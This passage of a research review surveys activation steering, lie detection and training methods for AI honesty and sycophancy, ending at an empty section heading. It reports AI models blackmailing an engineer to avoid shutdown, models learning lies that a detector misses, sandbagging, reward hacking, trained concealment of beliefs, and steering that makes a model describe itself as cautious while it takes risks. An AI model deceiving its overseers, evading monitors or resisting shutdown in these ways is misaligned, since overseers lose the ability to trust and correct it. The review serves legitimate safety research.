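Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reached a much less favourable view of steering. They tested honesty methods in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. According to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Herbster and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues' steering cut dishonesty on MASK by only about 15%, whereas their own target method cut it by about 60%.

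Researchers had trained some of the models in that study to lie, and these may not resemble models that learned to lie during ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines a more natural case, Chinese models whose developers train them to avoid or misstate facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly when asked repeatedly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge they usually suppress.

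The researchers wrote 90 test questions on these subjects and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts. They tried several methods on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with a separate model scoring the answers for accuracy and completeness. Three methods were the most reliable:

- removing the usual chat formatting and asking the model to complete a text in which an "Unbiased AI" answers
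- putting 16 truthful question-and-answer examples in the prompt
- fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

Other methods worked better than steering. Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller model. When the researchers pooled ten answers to each question, the share of facts the model revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The first two methods, which don't need access to activations, also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method eliminated false answers.

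Some of this improvement may have little to do with honesty. Examples from random chats also made the models more truthful, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods may weaken the models' ability to hide information without directly encouraging honesty. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor who only wants the facts, but a developer who wants the model to be honest about other subjects would need to test it on those subjects separately.

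Góral and colleagues found the opposite, that steering improved honesty more than fine-tuning did. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning raised MASK honesty from 20.8 to 28.2, while bell-curve steering raised it to 38.0. But they trained the model to reproduce the effects of steering, as Zou and colleagues had done, instead of training it on honest answers. They therefore compared two ways to apply an honesty direction, and their result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding.

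### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways, perhaps most importantly in their contrast data. Wang and colleagues built their vector from a single pair of answers, one admitting an intention to deceive and the other denying it. Casademunt and colleagues tried both that pair and a set of 306 pairs. In the larger set, both members of a pair contained the same statement, such as one about blue whales, but different instructions about whether to be accurate. Herbster and colleagues designed their 50 scenarios to show a model choosing between disclosing and hiding something over a whole reply, which neither the single pair nor the larger set shows.

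AuditBench gives some support to this explanation, since the new honesty vector did far better than the original tool on the same models. The method of applying the vector also changed, so this test can't separate the two effects. On MASK, though, the new vector scored 77.1% with the standard fixed method, only about four points below the target method. This suggests that most of the advantage came from the vector, the layer or the strength, rather than from choosing which tokens to steer.

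The choice of layer also matters. Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers of Llama and found the strongest effect about a third of the way through. Casademunt and colleagues tried only two positions, halfway and three quarters of the way through, and would have missed that layer. But their two models came from the Qwen family, and the best layer in Qwen3.6-27B, another Qwen model, was halfway through. This weakens layer choice as an explanation for their result.

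The type of lie may explain more. In MASK and the 50 scenarios, something in the prompt gives the model a reason to lie, and steering can weaken the prompt's influence. Censorship comes from training, and a censored answer may be closer to a learned habit than a decision to deceive. But the concealment in AuditBench also came from training, and steering worked well there. To settle the question, someone would need to build the 50-scenario vector for a censored model and test it on the same 90 questions.

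Until then, the reasonable conclusion is that honesty steering can work well when the direction comes from examples close to the intended use and someone has searched for the right layer. It is not yet a reliable substitute for fine-tuning on honest answers.

### When a truth probe doesn't control the answer

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on steering along a direction that tracks whether statements are true, in place of using the scenarios. When models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) played a European scholar living in 1500, they called 41 to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona.

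Truth probes shifted in the same way and classified these falsehoods as true. A monitor using such a probe could therefore miss the false answers, because the probe's output would match the character's answers instead of the model's default ones.

Removing the probe's direction should have brought the models back to the modern view if that direction were responsible for their answers. When Ghosh removed it, the persona's effect fell by only 0 to 13%. Another probe, placed where the model gives its answer, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer but accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. The models must have been using some other information to answer in character.

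Other probes show the same gap between detecting a trait and changing it. Ghosh is confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The result is compatible with the honesty-steering study, which changed behaviour by adding a vector built from honest and deflecting replies. But it means that a direction's high correlation with truth is poor evidence that the direction will make a model more honest.

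### How well lie detectors generalise

The target and mirror methods depend on a simple lie detector, a probe whose boundary determines which tokens to change. If the detector misses a new type of lie, neither method will correct it. Detectors can also be used in audits and in training, though training is riskier because the model might learn to evade them. *Avoiding AI Deception* examines this possibility.

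One of the simplest ways to detect a model's false answers is to ask the model about them. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models identified the false ones almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. Activation probes trained on the 306 pairs, in which only the instruction about accuracy differed, did nearly as well in the smaller model but worse in the larger one.

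Training a specialised detector has been less successful. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, including factual lies, flattery and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming or denying an ability). They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the types and tested them on the rest.

AUROC measures a detector's performance as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model. Adding more varied training data didn't help. Detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. For example, a detector trained on lies denying one kind of ability worked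 on lies denying another, but not on factual lies.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The model may not know why it gave an answer, some apparent lies may be automatic responses to a cue, and a persona may temporarily change what the model believes. The labels were also uncertain, since about 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. The study tested fine-tuned language models rather than activation probes, so it doesn't directly measure how the honesty boundary would perform.

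Cooney, Africa and Irving tested probes more directly at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They tried four detectors on 31 models of widely different sizes that were prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. They also tried the detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief, after checking the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held it. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models.

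Only an LLM judge that read the models' written reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. That figure is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. A developer who tests an honesty boundary only on prompted lies may therefore greatly overestimate how well it would catch a model that has learned through training to lie.

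## Building the change into training

Developers can also make these changes during training. As with the weight edits described earlier, the finished model then behaves differently without an extra program adjusting its activations as it runs, but the developer can't switch the change off for one conversation. Because the change is in the weights, people who download an open model get it too, even if they know nothing about steering. Later training may undo it.

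### Whether the change survives later training

To measure this risk, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote two changes directly into the weights of five open models and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. One change suppressed refusals and the other shortened answers. The edit for shorter answers was

W′ = W + a d dᵀW

where W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, d is the direction for brevity and a is the strength. If the matrix's output had a projection of 2 on d, a strength of 0.5 raises it to 3. An output with a projection of zero stays at zero, so this edit can strengthen a trait but can't introduce one.

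Supervised fine-tuning removed, on average, 69% of the effect of suppressing refusals, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. It removed 27% of the brevity effect on average, but all of it in one model. Reinforcement learning left both changes almost intact, but it used different data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer in general.

Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the weight edit, even when the old behaviour came back, so the models must have recovered it in some other way. Finding the edit still in the weights is therefore no evidence that it still works, and anyone who fine-tunes such a model has to test its behaviour again.

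### Rewarding similarity to a direction

Perhaps the most obvious way to train in a trait is to reward activations for pointing along its direction. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, did this for honesty in Llama-2-13b-chat, now a very old model. The direction came from true-or-false questions, each paired with an honest or a dishonest persona and answer. Ackerman then trained attention weights in layers 11 to 17 to reduce

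loss = 0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2 + a small multiple of the ordinary token loss

Here cos(h, v) is the cosine similarity between the activation and the honesty direction. For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it is about 0.89, so the first part of the loss is about 0.03. That part would be 0.25 for a perpendicular activation and 0.5 for one pointing the opposite way. The token loss, which rewards correct answers, keeps the output from becoming gibberish.

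On 20 morally ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the tuned model more honest than the original in 65% of cases and less honest in 15%. For steering at run time, the figures were 60% and 20%. For ordinary fine-tuning on the same true-or-false questions, both figures were 30%, so that method had no visible effect on honesty outside the quiz format.

Across all 41 open-ended test prompts, the tuned models' small advantage over steering could be due to chance. Their advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was statistically reliable, but the ordinary fine-tuning used only single-letter answers, which is a weak way to teach honesty. Ackerman also found that the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

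### Steering towards the unwanted trait

Preventative steering sounds as if it should do the opposite of what the developer wants. While the model trains on data that might teach it a bad trait, a program adds the vector for that trait to its activations:

h′ = h + αv during training, and h′ = h afterwards

Suppose some training answers are flattering, and the model would fit them best with a projection of 3 on the flattery direction. Its own projection is 1. Ordinary training would raise it to 3, and the model would learn to flatter. If steering adds the missing 2 units during training, the model's own projection stays at 1. If steering adds 3 units, the total is 4, so training lowers the model's own projection to 0 to bring the total back to 3. When the developer removes the steering vector, the model flatters less than it did before training.

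*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on deliberately evil answers. Training pushed the activations toward the evil direction without steering (cosine similarity 0.012) and away from it with steering at a strength of 2 (−0.021). After training, the steered model's own projection onto the evil direction was 7.0 units below the original model's, while ordinary training had raised the projection by 5.7 units.

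The model's evil score was 92 out of 100 after ordinary training, 33 after training with a strength of 2, and 3 with a strength of 9. A random vector of the same length hardly helped, so not just any disturbance during training would lower the score this much.

But the protection also blocked harmless learning. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, ordinary training produced a model that wrote 99% in capitals. With a steering strength of 2, this fell to 51%, and stronger settings blocked the capitals too. If a developer wants a model to learn a skill from flawed data, the model could learn much less of the skill.

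The reversed push in the example with invented numbers is one cause of the protection but doesn't fully explain it. Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction, without any steering, and the model became just as evil. It must have learned the trait through changes in other directions. Forcing that part of the signal to point away from evil reduced the score to 0.5 after one pass through the data, but doing so for longer made the model incoherent.

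With steering, the push pointed away from the trait in all nine combinations of trait and model in the main comparison, but the model's behaviour didn't always change much. Qwen2.5-7B's score for hallucination (inventing facts) fell only from 99 to 86, and in a further test on Qwen3-4B the hallucination score barely changed.

A related method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to show the bad trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, it prevented the evil trait much better than preventative steering did, with a score of 0.9 compared with 55.8. Preventative steering was much better at reducing a trait the model already had, so the choice between them depends partly on whether the model already has the trait.

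*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three models and also measured refusals. Training on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the corresponding trait to between 89 and 100% in each model. The table shows how much of the trait remained at a steering strength of 3, and how often harmful requests succeeded on the HarmBench test after training on the hallucination data.

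| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. The change in refusals happened to make the models safer, but the hallucination data had probably weakened their refusals, and the vector may mostly have offset that damage. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In Llama, for example, successful attacks rose from 8.2 to 11.9% on HarmBench, while compliance with unsafe requests fell slightly on another test. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise. General-knowledge scores and coherence hardly changed,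 so a developer who checked only those would have missed the large change in refusals.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted concept during training instead of supplying it. The developer first finds a set of perpendicular directions, u₁ to uₖ, that represent the concept. During training, a program projects all of them out of each activation:

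h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − … − (h · uₖ)uₖ

It does the same to the training signal on its way back through the model, so neither has a component along the concept. After training, the developer stops the projection and hopes the model has learned its task without relying on the concept.

Grant and colleagues' experiment with removing part of the training signal suggests how this could fail. Concept ablation goes further by also removing the direction from the activations, but a model might still learn the trait through directions the developer didn't find.

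*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with other methods in nine experiments. Each training set taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one, the answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the aim was a model that spoke French without becoming broadly misaligned. Checking for both traits is a better test because a method that stopped all learning would pass a check for the unwanted trait alone.

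On average, concept ablation and a penalty for changing the model's output on unrelated text both offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. The method that Riché and colleagues introduced had the best average results. They train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the bad trait, keep it attached and unchanged while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first adapter. The margins of error were wide and the ranking varied between experiments, so this is weak evidence for choosing one method over another.

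The adapters had a clearer advantage over inoculation prompting, which depends on the model being able to show the bad trait when asked. In three experiments where prompts couldn't produce the trait reliably, the adapters worked in all three and preventative steering worked in two. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the training instruction, including some that negated it, could also bring the bad trait back.

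### Matching a manipulative prompt to a plain one

Activation consistency training doesn't need a direction for the trait at all. It uses pairs of prompts, such as a plain arithmetic question and the same question with a remark that the user prefers a wrong answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to process the second prompt as they had processed the first, by reducing

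loss = average over tokens and layers of ‖h(manipulative prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. If one token's activation is (2, 1) on the manipulative prompt and (1, 3) on the plain one, it contributes 1² + 2² = 5. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable. The method needs no example answers.

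Before training, the researchers copied activations from the plain prompt into the manipulative one to see whether perfect consistency would help. When they copied at every layer, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%. Training raised it to 64%, so it achieved less than half the gain from copying at every layer.

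Across five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method reduced sycophancy about as well as a simpler alternative, which trains the model to respond to the manipulative prompt with the answer it gives to the plain one. The two methods differed much more on jailbreaks. The last column below covers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
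|---|---|---|
| Match activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Match answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Match both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Irpan and colleagues expected matching activations either to be too difficult or to work much better than matching answers, and they say they were wrong. Matching answers is also easier to add to a normal training pipeline. The main advantage of matching activations is that it caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

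A later paper, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that activation matching works well against sycophancy, averaged over five models. But when users repeatedly rejected Gemma-3-27B's answers, the model displayed worse frustration after activation matching than with no training. The method also failed against attacks that put words into the start of the model's reply. Those words come after the shared prompt, so the activations being matched were probably already the same, and training had almost nothing to correct. Matching answers instead of activations worked in both cases.

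Consistency training can also preserve bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute applied the method to models deliberately trained to misbehave. Activation matching cut reward hacking, or cheating to score well on a task, by 55 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17, but it raised sycophancy by 19. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic on the plain prompts too, so training copied that behaviour. Irpan and colleagues had avoided this problem on jailbreaks by keeping only examples where the model behaved safely on the plain prompt.

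A more basic objection is that a user's hint is sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models with four consistency methods and then tested correct hints as well as wrong ones. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones under every method, so the models became less sycophantic partly by giving less weight to users' hints in general. This follows from the training loss, which is lowest when the model ignores the hint altogether.

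The position of the hint also mattered. All the hints in training came before the question. For hints of similar strength, activation matching in Llama-3.1-8B removed 82% of the harmful influence when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. Earlier tests had used only wrong hints and had not moved the trained hint, so they could not have revealed either problem.

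Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained models on harmless data for 125 steps. All of them became more easily swayed, but so did the original model. After allowing for that, the researchers found no clear evidence that the protection had worn off.

### Training against a detector

A developer with a good lie detector can penalise the model during training whenever the detector fires. The model can avoid the penalty either by telling the truth or by lying in a way the detector misses. If it learns to do the latter, the developer has a dishonest model and a detector that no longer works on it.

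In *Avoiding AI Deception*, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested which outcome occurs. The researchers built 65,000 simulated conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained detectors on 5% of them. They then simulated human reviewers who preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the detector had missed the lie, but only 12% of the time if the detector had flagged it. They trained Llama 3 models on these preferences.

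A fairly good detector can still fail. A lie beats the truth 73% of the time when the detector misses it and 12% of the time when the detector catches it. If the detector catches 65% of lies, an average lie wins 0.35 × 73% + 0.65 × 12% of the time, or about 33%, so honesty does better on average. But if training finds a kind of lie that the detector always misses, it will favour that kind, because those lies still win 73% of the time.

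That is roughly what happened. In GRPO training, a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. Models trained this way lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60 to 70% of lies, but less than 25% of the time when it caught over 80%. The detector almost always missed the lies that remained. Models trained with DPO lied about half as much on average. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so a model has less chance to find lies the detector misses.

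Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original, honest model also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty cut lying under GRPO from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. FAR.AI recommends using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, together with DPO and a substantial penalty of this kind. But a developer can measure the catch rate only on known lies, and detectors often do much worse on new types.

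Representation tuning carries some of the same risk, since it trains the model to score well on an internal measurement. After tuning, a high projection on the honesty direction shows that the training met its objective, but it is poor evidence that the model is honest. To check for honesty, a developer needs a test that played no part in the training.

### Training on reasons and examples

These methods are worth using only if ordinary training doesn't work better. The most useful comparison is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic reduced bad behaviour by changing the training data. In the company's tests, a model acting as an agent could reach its goal or avoid shutdown by, for example, blackmailing an engineer.

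The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations very similar to the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and trained it on those answers with the instructions removed. This cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples cut it to about 1%. The reasons given in the answers reduced misbehaviour more than the good behaviour alone did.

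Even so, training on examples close to the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in situations very different from the test far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Such training can make a problem harder to find without doing much to solve it.

Training on advice about other people's dilemmas worked better. In these examples, a user rather than the AI is tempted to break a rule, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples close to the tests, and the resulting model did best in the audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the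 misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

In another experiment, training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. That is encouraging, but this reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction as the documents, so it is an easier test of durability than the unrelated fine-tuning that undid some of the weight edits.

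Kutasov and colleagues did not compare their data with activation-based training, and the other studies used smaller models and different tests, so we can't tell from these results which approach is better. For a broad aim such as honesty or good character, training on varied examples with reasons is the more sensible starting point, because it has improved behaviour in situations very different from those in training. Activation-based training suits the narrower case where a developer has to train on flawed data and already knows which trait the model might pick up from it.

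## Testing whether behaviour has changed

After a developer steers or retrains a model, the trait must be measured again, and the easiest measurements can mislead. A model's answers to a questionnaire can change while its decisions stay the same, and a model that seems to flatter users less may just agree with them less often, whether or not they are right. Models have also become good at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

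### Multiple choice and free text

The simplest test offers the model two answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and reads off its preference without having it write anything. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score called a logit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turns the logits of the two answers, z⁺ and z⁻, into a probability:

P(trait) = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

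If the two answers' logits are 1 and 2 before steering and 2 and 1 afterwards, the first answer's share of their combined probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. This test needs no judge and gives the same score every time because it involves no random sampling. But it doesn't measure anything else the model might say. If steering made the model likely to start with gibberish and left the two answers with only 1% of the total probability, the score could still be 0.73.

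Raj steered four models on seven behaviours, using one set of questions to choose the layer and strength and another to measure the effect. Results on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, so steering vectors that worked well on the first set nearly always worked well on the second. But both sets were multiple choice, and the effects carried over unevenly to free text.

An effect that appears in multiple-choice answers can disappear in free text. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people change it. The steered model chose to authorise a change to a more formal tone when the question listed the options, but when they asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

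Reading a single reply can cause the opposite mistake. The same researchers steered the model towards short-term thinking and had it complete a sentence about taking a new car now or waiting a year for a better one. With steering, the next word was equally likely to be "latter" or "immediate", at 39% each, whereas without it "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens. The model wrote that it would wait, which made the steering seem to have failed, but another sample could easily have gone the other way.

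To test whether steering has changed a model's behaviour, Pres and colleagues write two continuations for each open question, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and measure how steering changes the likelihood of each. Measuring them separately shows whether steering makes good answers more likely or bad ones less likely. A steering vector meant to reduce hallucination, for example, mostly made invented answers less likely and did little to make truthful ones more likely.

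Multiple choice is more dependable for ranking methods. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared several kinds of vector on multiple-choice and free-text tests, with GPT-4 rating the free text from 1 to 10. The difference of means did best on most datasets in both tests. Multiple choice is therefore reasonable for shortlisting vectors, but the final test should use free text in the setting where the model will work.

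### Checking the judge

An LLM judge usually scores the free text. The judge in AxBench, the steering benchmark, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the target concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The benchmark combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent answer that is full of the concept but only partly follows the instruction scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the answer ignores the instruction, it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.33. A vector therefore can't score well by making the model talk about one subject whatever the user asks.

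*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) checked this kind of judging in a small trial that compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of Danish students. The students were more generous on some of the scores, but there was no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini favoured one steering method over another. The paper also reports that some answers matched the target concept but still got a concept score of 0.

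To check a judge, a researcher can have people score a sample of replies, without telling them which came from the steered model, and compare their scores with the judge's. High overall agreement isn't enough, because if only 10% of replies are flattering, a judge that never detects flattery will still agree with people 90% of the time.

The judge's errors do the most damage when they differ between the steered and unsteered replies. Suppose half of a model's replies flatter the user both before and after steering. If the judge catches 90% of the flattery in ordinary replies but only 60% in the slightly odd prose of the steered model, the measured rate will fall from 45% to 30% even though the true rate is unchanged. The researcher should therefore check agreement separately for each version of the model.

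A program can replace the judge for some tasks. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check whether a reply obeys a rule, such as containing no commas, and uses the judge only to decide whether the reply is coherent and answers the question.

Using the same judge for tuning and for the final score is also risky, because tuning will favour whatever that judge scores too highly. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, searched for the best steering strengths with a small text classifier and used GPT-5.1 for the final comparison.

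### Controls and individual questions

The basic control for the size of the push is a random vector of the same length as the trait vector. Raj also uses a label-shuffled vector, made by randomly assigning the example activations to "trait" and "no trait" before subtracting one group's average from the other's. This vector comes from the same texts as the trait vector but has no systematic connection with the trait.

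Raj's third control disturbs the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real vector does. Raj measures this disturbance with KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Matching the disturbance can be fairer than matching length, because a random vector may point mostly in directions that have little effect on the later layers. The real vectors did substantially better than all three controls.

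One random direction isn't enough, since its effect could be unusually large or small. In their study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random directions for each model and measured every vector's effect in standard deviations of the random effects. If the random effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, a vector with an effect of 0.10 scores 5. They count an effect as real only if it scores above 3.5, which is also the 1% critical value for a t-test with eight observations.

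Averages can hide questions on which steering backfires. If steering changes the probability of a candid answer on five questions by +0.4, +0.3, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the average change is +0.14, but the model becomes less likely to answer candidly on two of the five. Anyone who has calculated the average already has the data to report how many questions got worse.

Comparing results on the same question before and after steering also removes the variation between questions. To get a margin of error, Raj draws 10,000 random samples from these per-question changes, averages each sample, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the averages. Pres and colleagues concentrate on examples where the unsteered model shows the least preference for the right answer, since the other examples leave little room for improvement.

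### What a model says about itself and what it does

Psychologists often measure traits with inventories, in which people rate how well each statement in a list describes them. They also use situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask what the person would do. Blas and colleagues gave 14 open models both types of test while steering their Big Five traits, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. In one situation, the model is walking home and sees children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog.

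The two tests gave different results about which vectors and layers work best for steering. The researchers compared six kinds of vector, and the best one, a difference of means built from first-person statements, had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons on the situational test but only 47.3% on the inventory. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers on the situational test, but there was no clear pattern on the inventory. A researcher who relied on the inventory could easily choose the wrong vector or layer.

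A situational test still shows only what the model says it would do. In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues compared how models described themselves with what they decided. They steered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B in two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, a player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player decides how far to pump up a balloon. In both, going further can bring a larger reward but raises the risk of a loss.

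The models also completed two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take specific kinds of risk. The researchers added each vector at the same layers and strength in the games and the questionnaires. They ran the games in separate sessions from the questionnaires so that a model's description of itself could not influence its choices.

The nine extraction methods drew on four kinds of source. The table shows each source's median effect, measured in standard deviations of the random effects. Values below 3.5 don't stand out from chance.

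| Source of the vector | Methods | Example of the risky side | Effect on decisions | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | An order to flip as many cards as possible | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 2 | Games in which the model itself chose to go further | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 3 | Someone who puts much of their income into a volatile stock | 0.7 | 6.6 |
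| Big Five profiles | 2 | Someone outgoing and imaginative, with no mention of risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on descriptions and profiles gave 40 combinations of method, model and game, and 40 of method, model and questionnaire. The vectors clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases but the game decisions in none, so a steered model could describe itself as a keen risk-taker and still play as before. This pattern held at strengths from half the usual value to eight times it.

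Vectors built from the model's own choices changed its decisions in all 16 cases but had only 7% as much effect in the other game. They seem to have captured how to play one game boldly rather than a general willingness to take risks.

Task instructions affected both decisions and questionnaires, but much of their effect on decisions had little to do with risk. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to choose a large number. The researchers removed from the vectors 12 directions for surface cues, including quantities, task wording and answer format. The task-instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on decisions, which was no longer distinguishable from chance at any strength, while the own-choice vectors kept 74%.

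The researchers also combined a vector that changes decisions with one that changes questionnaire answers, and the combination moved both in the same direction 91% of the time. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, decisions and answers moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with white-box access could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

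The study covers one trait, fairly small models and single decisions, so long tasks might give different results. Vectors built from descriptions can still change some conduct. When a chatbot flatters a user, for example, the reply itself is the conduct, and persona vectors do change such replies.

A questionnaire can't establish that a model's behaviour has changed, because the model's answers can change a lot without any change in its decisions. A developer who wants an agent to be careful with money should give it simulated money to manage in several different tasks and see what it does.

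### Less flattery or less agreement

Many tests for sycophancy count how often a model agrees with the user's opinions or mistakes, so a model that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) avoids this by having the user take both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks the Earth is flat in one conversation and round in the other.

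Buchan tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 25 topics, collecting 20 replies to each side. A program classified whether each reply agreed, and its labels matched human judgement on 95 to 96% of the 100 replies checked.

Testing both sides of a question helps even before any steering. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and disagreed about as often with the reverse, so it had a stable preference. The first result alone would have looked like flattery. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, with an average agreement of 93%.

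Buchan then built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation before agreeing replies from the average before disagreeing ones. Steering with it cut agreement on the seven flattery topics by 89%. Agreement with correct facts, which had started at a similar level (96%), also fell, by 14% in one analysis and 20% in another. The steered model was less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines don't cause autism.

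A test using only the false claims would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with them anyway. The vector still reduced flattery by about 75 percentage points more than it reduced factual agreement. A random direction, tried on only some of the topics, produced a gap of 7 points.

The flattery also depended on the prompt, which asked the model to talk casually, like a friend. Under a neutral prompt, the model agreed with the same opinions only 5% of the time. Steering at half the earlier strength then lowered its agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% under the friendly prompt. A constant vector may therefore do the most harm in conversations with little flattery to remove.

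The lower of the unsteered model's two agreement rates on a topic predicted fairly well how much steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.84 on 12 new topics. But predictions for individual topics could still be far off. Buchan expected a reduction of 72% for a topic about the ethics of zoos and found only 24%.

These results come from one model. The same method barely worked on Mistral-7B, where agreement on the flattery topics fell only from 96% to 85%. The vector also separates agreement from disagreement by construction. A persona vector built from instructions to flatter or be candid might be more specific, but a developer can find out only by testing both sides. The problem extends beyond steering, since consistency training also made models give less weight to correct hints.

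### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

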